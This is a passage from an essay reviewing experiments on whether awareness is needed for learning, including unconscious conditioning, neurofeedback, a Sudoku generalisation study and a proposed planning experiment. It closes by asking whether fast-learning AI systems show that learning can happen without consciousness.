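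*The value of consciousness* (2025) treats the experiments by Skora and colleagues as fairly decisive evidence that people need awareness for this type of learning. The experiments are good evidence against the 2008 result, but other findings leave the general question more open. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, reported that people could learn from unseen cues as long as they were attending to the right place. In *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, monkeys with brain damage that affected part of their vision searched for a hidden location with their eyes, and a visual signal appeared when they found it. When the signal appeared in the affected part of their vision, they kept searching nearby, as if they hadn't consciously seen it or weren't sure that they had.

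### Learning from one's own brain activity

The experiment that Kawato and Cortese described comes from *Unconscious reinforcement learning of hidden brain states supported by confidence* (Cortese, Lau and Kawato, 2020). The cue was a pattern in the participant's own brain activity. The choice that matched it was rewarded about 80% of the time, and the other choice about 20%. The 18 participants didn't know that the scanner was controlling the task, so they knew neither the cue nor the rule.

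People did learn, but only slightly. They chose the better option 52.4% of the time in the first session, which could have been chance, and 53.9% in the second. In a third session, dots on the screen gradually began to move in the direction that the program had read from the person's brain. Sixteen of the 18 people then worked out the rule and could state it, and the average rose to 71%. By Meister's measure, people knew about 0.009 bits in the second session and 0.27 in the third, roughly 30 times as much.

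The contrast suggests that a visible cue makes a rule much easier to find. But the visible movement also turned a complicated pattern of brain activity into a simple difference between left and right, which would help any learner, conscious or not.

### Knowing the rule

Conditioning experiments test whether people need to know that one event predicts another to learn a response to the first. In one common version, a person repeatedly hears a tone followed by a puff of air to the eye, and eventually blinks at the tone. In delay conditioning the tone continues until the puff, while in trace conditioning a gap separates them.

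*In the Blink of an Eye* summarises a long dispute about these experiments. Clark and Squire concluded that people need to know that the tone predicts the puff in order to learn when there is a gap between the two (trace conditioning), but not when they overlap (delay conditioning). In their view, the cerebellum can connect overlapping events without help from the cortex. Lovibond and Shanks were among the critics who argued that nobody had proved unconscious conditioning in either case. The two sides disagree mainly about delay conditioning. It is less disputed that trace conditioning draws on working memory, since the learner has to remember the tone during the gap.

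A person might need working memory to bridge the gap without needing to be aware of what it holds. *Replicating the unconscious working memory effect* (2026), a multi-site study, suggests that working memory can operate on information people don't consciously see, although those who were better at detecting the information also did better on the memory task.

The answer can also depend on which response researchers measure. Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt (2014), in *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination*, compared 16 people who knew which images signalled a threat with 18 who didn't. Only those who knew showed learning in their skin conductance, which rises with sweating, but those who didn't know still showed learning in their startle reflex.

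### A Sudoku technique

In *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?*, Nam and McClelland studied a skill that depends much more on reasoning. In Sudoku, every row, column and three-by-three box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. Sometimes a digit can go in only one cell of a row, because copies of it elsewhere in the grid rule out the other empty cells. Players call this a hidden single.

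The researchers recruited 271 adults online, after screening out people with Sudoku experience. A tutorial explained the reasoning for one puzzle without stating a general rule. People then solved 25 practice puzzles, with an explanation after each mistake, followed by 64 test puzzles. The practice puzzles all used the same target cell and took the key digits from a set of four. The test puzzles varied the digits, the position and whether the player had to use a row or a column.

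Only 88 people learned the technique reliably by the end of practice, but most of them learned it fast. The researchers estimated that about a third were using it from the first practice puzzle, 78% by the fifth and 93% by the tenth. New digits did not affect their performance. Switching between rows and columns initially slowed them by about a quarter and reduced their accuracy to 85%, but both effects soon faded.

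A neural network built for Sudoku needed 300 different puzzles and tens of thousands of presentations to reach similar accuracy. It then failed every puzzle with new key digits. When the researchers built in the idea that digits are interchangeable, it needed only 25 different puzzles, but still required 40,000 presentations in total.

Education was closely related to success. Forty people had taken neither algebra nor geometry at school, and none of them learned the technique reliably. At the average success rate, about 13 would have. Of those who had taken both subjects, 44% succeeded. Nam and McClelland suggest that mathematics lessons teach people to treat particular numbers as examples of something general, which would be a form of meta-learning. However, they didn't assign anyone to take algebra, and people who take it may differ in other ways, such as their experience with tests.

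People who learned the technique could usually explain it. Two raters judged written explanations from people who had solved a final puzzle. They classed the method as valid in 79% of their ratings for people who had consistently used the technique, compared with 12% for those who had been guessing between the two most likely digits.

This is evidence that people who learn such a technique usually know the rule. But the researchers asked for explanations only after 89 practice and test puzzles, so people may have put their method into words long after they began to use it. People also seemed to improve in sudden jumps, but these may not be signs of conscious insight, because rats' performance jumped in a similar way when they learned the simple rules in Bähner and colleagues' experiment.

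### What do reports of awareness measure?

Researchers can test awareness by asking people whether they saw something, or by having them guess what it was and counting the correct answers. People who saw a faint shape may say they saw nothing, which makes learning look unconscious when it wasn't. But a correct guess doesn't prove awareness, because people sometimes guess correctly without feeling that they saw anything. In the second arrow experiment, people were right about masked arrows 65% of the time. Travers and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since any glimpses of the arrows should have made learning easier.

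Short awareness tests are a particular problem for claims of unconscious learning. Suppose someone sees well enough to be right 65% of the time and takes a test of 24 two-choice questions. They need at least 18 correct answers for the result to differ reliably from guessing, which they will manage only about one time in five. The other four times, a researcher could wrongly classify them as unaware. Such mistakes matter because Reber, Samimizad and Mormann (2018), in *Cue discriminability predicts instrumental conditioning*, found that how well people could tell the cues apart predicted how well they learned.

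Tests of whether people know a rule can also be insensitive. *Awareness in contextual cuing with extended and concurrent explicit tests* (Smyth and Shanks, 2008) examines how people get faster at finding an object when the same arrangement of objects reappears. People often seem not to recognise these arrangements, but a longer test revealed knowledge that shorter ones had missed.

Even a perfect test of awareness would not show whether knowing the rule caused the learning. A person might work out a rule and then apply it, or notice that they keep choosing correctly and work out the rule from that. Asking people about the rule during the task would show which came first, but it might also prompt them to look for one.

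Telling some people the rule in advance is a better test of whether awareness helps learning. *Learning to suppress a location does not depend on knowing which location* cites studies in which people learned regularities in a stream of stimuli no better when researchers had told them about the regularities. In another study, though, people given explicit instructions responded faster to repeating nonsense words. An explicit rule would probably help much more with a Sudoku technique. But telling people a rule also gives them information they might not otherwise have, so a benefit wouldn't show that awareness itself helped.

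### An experiment on conscious planning

Nobody seems to have manipulated conscious planning itself while counting how many examples people need. Researchers could do this with games like those of Tsividis and colleagues. Everyone would get a pause of a few seconds before each move, and different groups would do different things during it:

- One group would be free to think.
- Another would work out where a moving dot would end up after several steps, which should interfere with looking ahead in the game.
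- A third would remember a series of tones, an equally difficult task that needs no looking ahead.

The main measure would be how many times players had to touch the objects before they knew the rules and could win on a new board. If the dot task increased this number more than the tones did, planning would be helping people learn from fewer examples. Some players in each group would know the rules from the start, so their results would show how much the dot task interfered with finding a route rather than with discovering the rules.

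This would test planning, but not whether it has to be conscious. To test that, the researchers could briefly show the next few steps of a useful route, either visibly or behind a mask, and adjust the displays until both kinds of hint had the same effect on the player's next move. If people with visible hints still needed fewer examples afterwards, awareness of the plan would be a likely reason. But masked hints may be too weak to influence a complicated choice at all, as the masked symbols were in Skora and colleagues' experiments.

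### Do fast-learning machines settle the question?

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 don't prove that fast learning is possible without consciousness, because nobody has established that Astra isn't conscious. Someone who believes that fast learning requires consciousness could use the same results to argue that Astra is conscious, but they would also be assuming what they need to prove.

Simpler programs provide better evidence about whether fast learning requires awareness. BPL learned new letters from one example about as accurately as people did, and EMPA learned many games in about as few steps as people did. Hardly anyone thinks either program is conscious. If neither is, at least some fast learning doesn't require consciousness. But both programs started with concepts their designers had chosen for the task, so consciousness might still matter for acquiring such concepts or for learning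 quickly in many different areas.

Even a clear case of fast learning without consciousness wouldn't show how people learn. A calculator multiplies without human working memory, but a person multiplying in their head depends on it. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* discusses the more modest hypothesis that conscious perception makes a group of mental abilities easier. Travers and colleagues make a similar claim about learning. Awareness could speed up learning in people even if machines can learn just as fast without it.

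If "conscious" means access consciousness, a language model meets at least part of the definition, because it can use its record of a game to reason, describe the rules and choose its next move. Its success therefore can't show that access is unnecessary. It might show that feeling is unnecessary, if researchers could establish that the model feels nothing. The experiments with people can't separate access from feeling, because a mask that works removes both the experience of seeing a symbol and the ability to report it.
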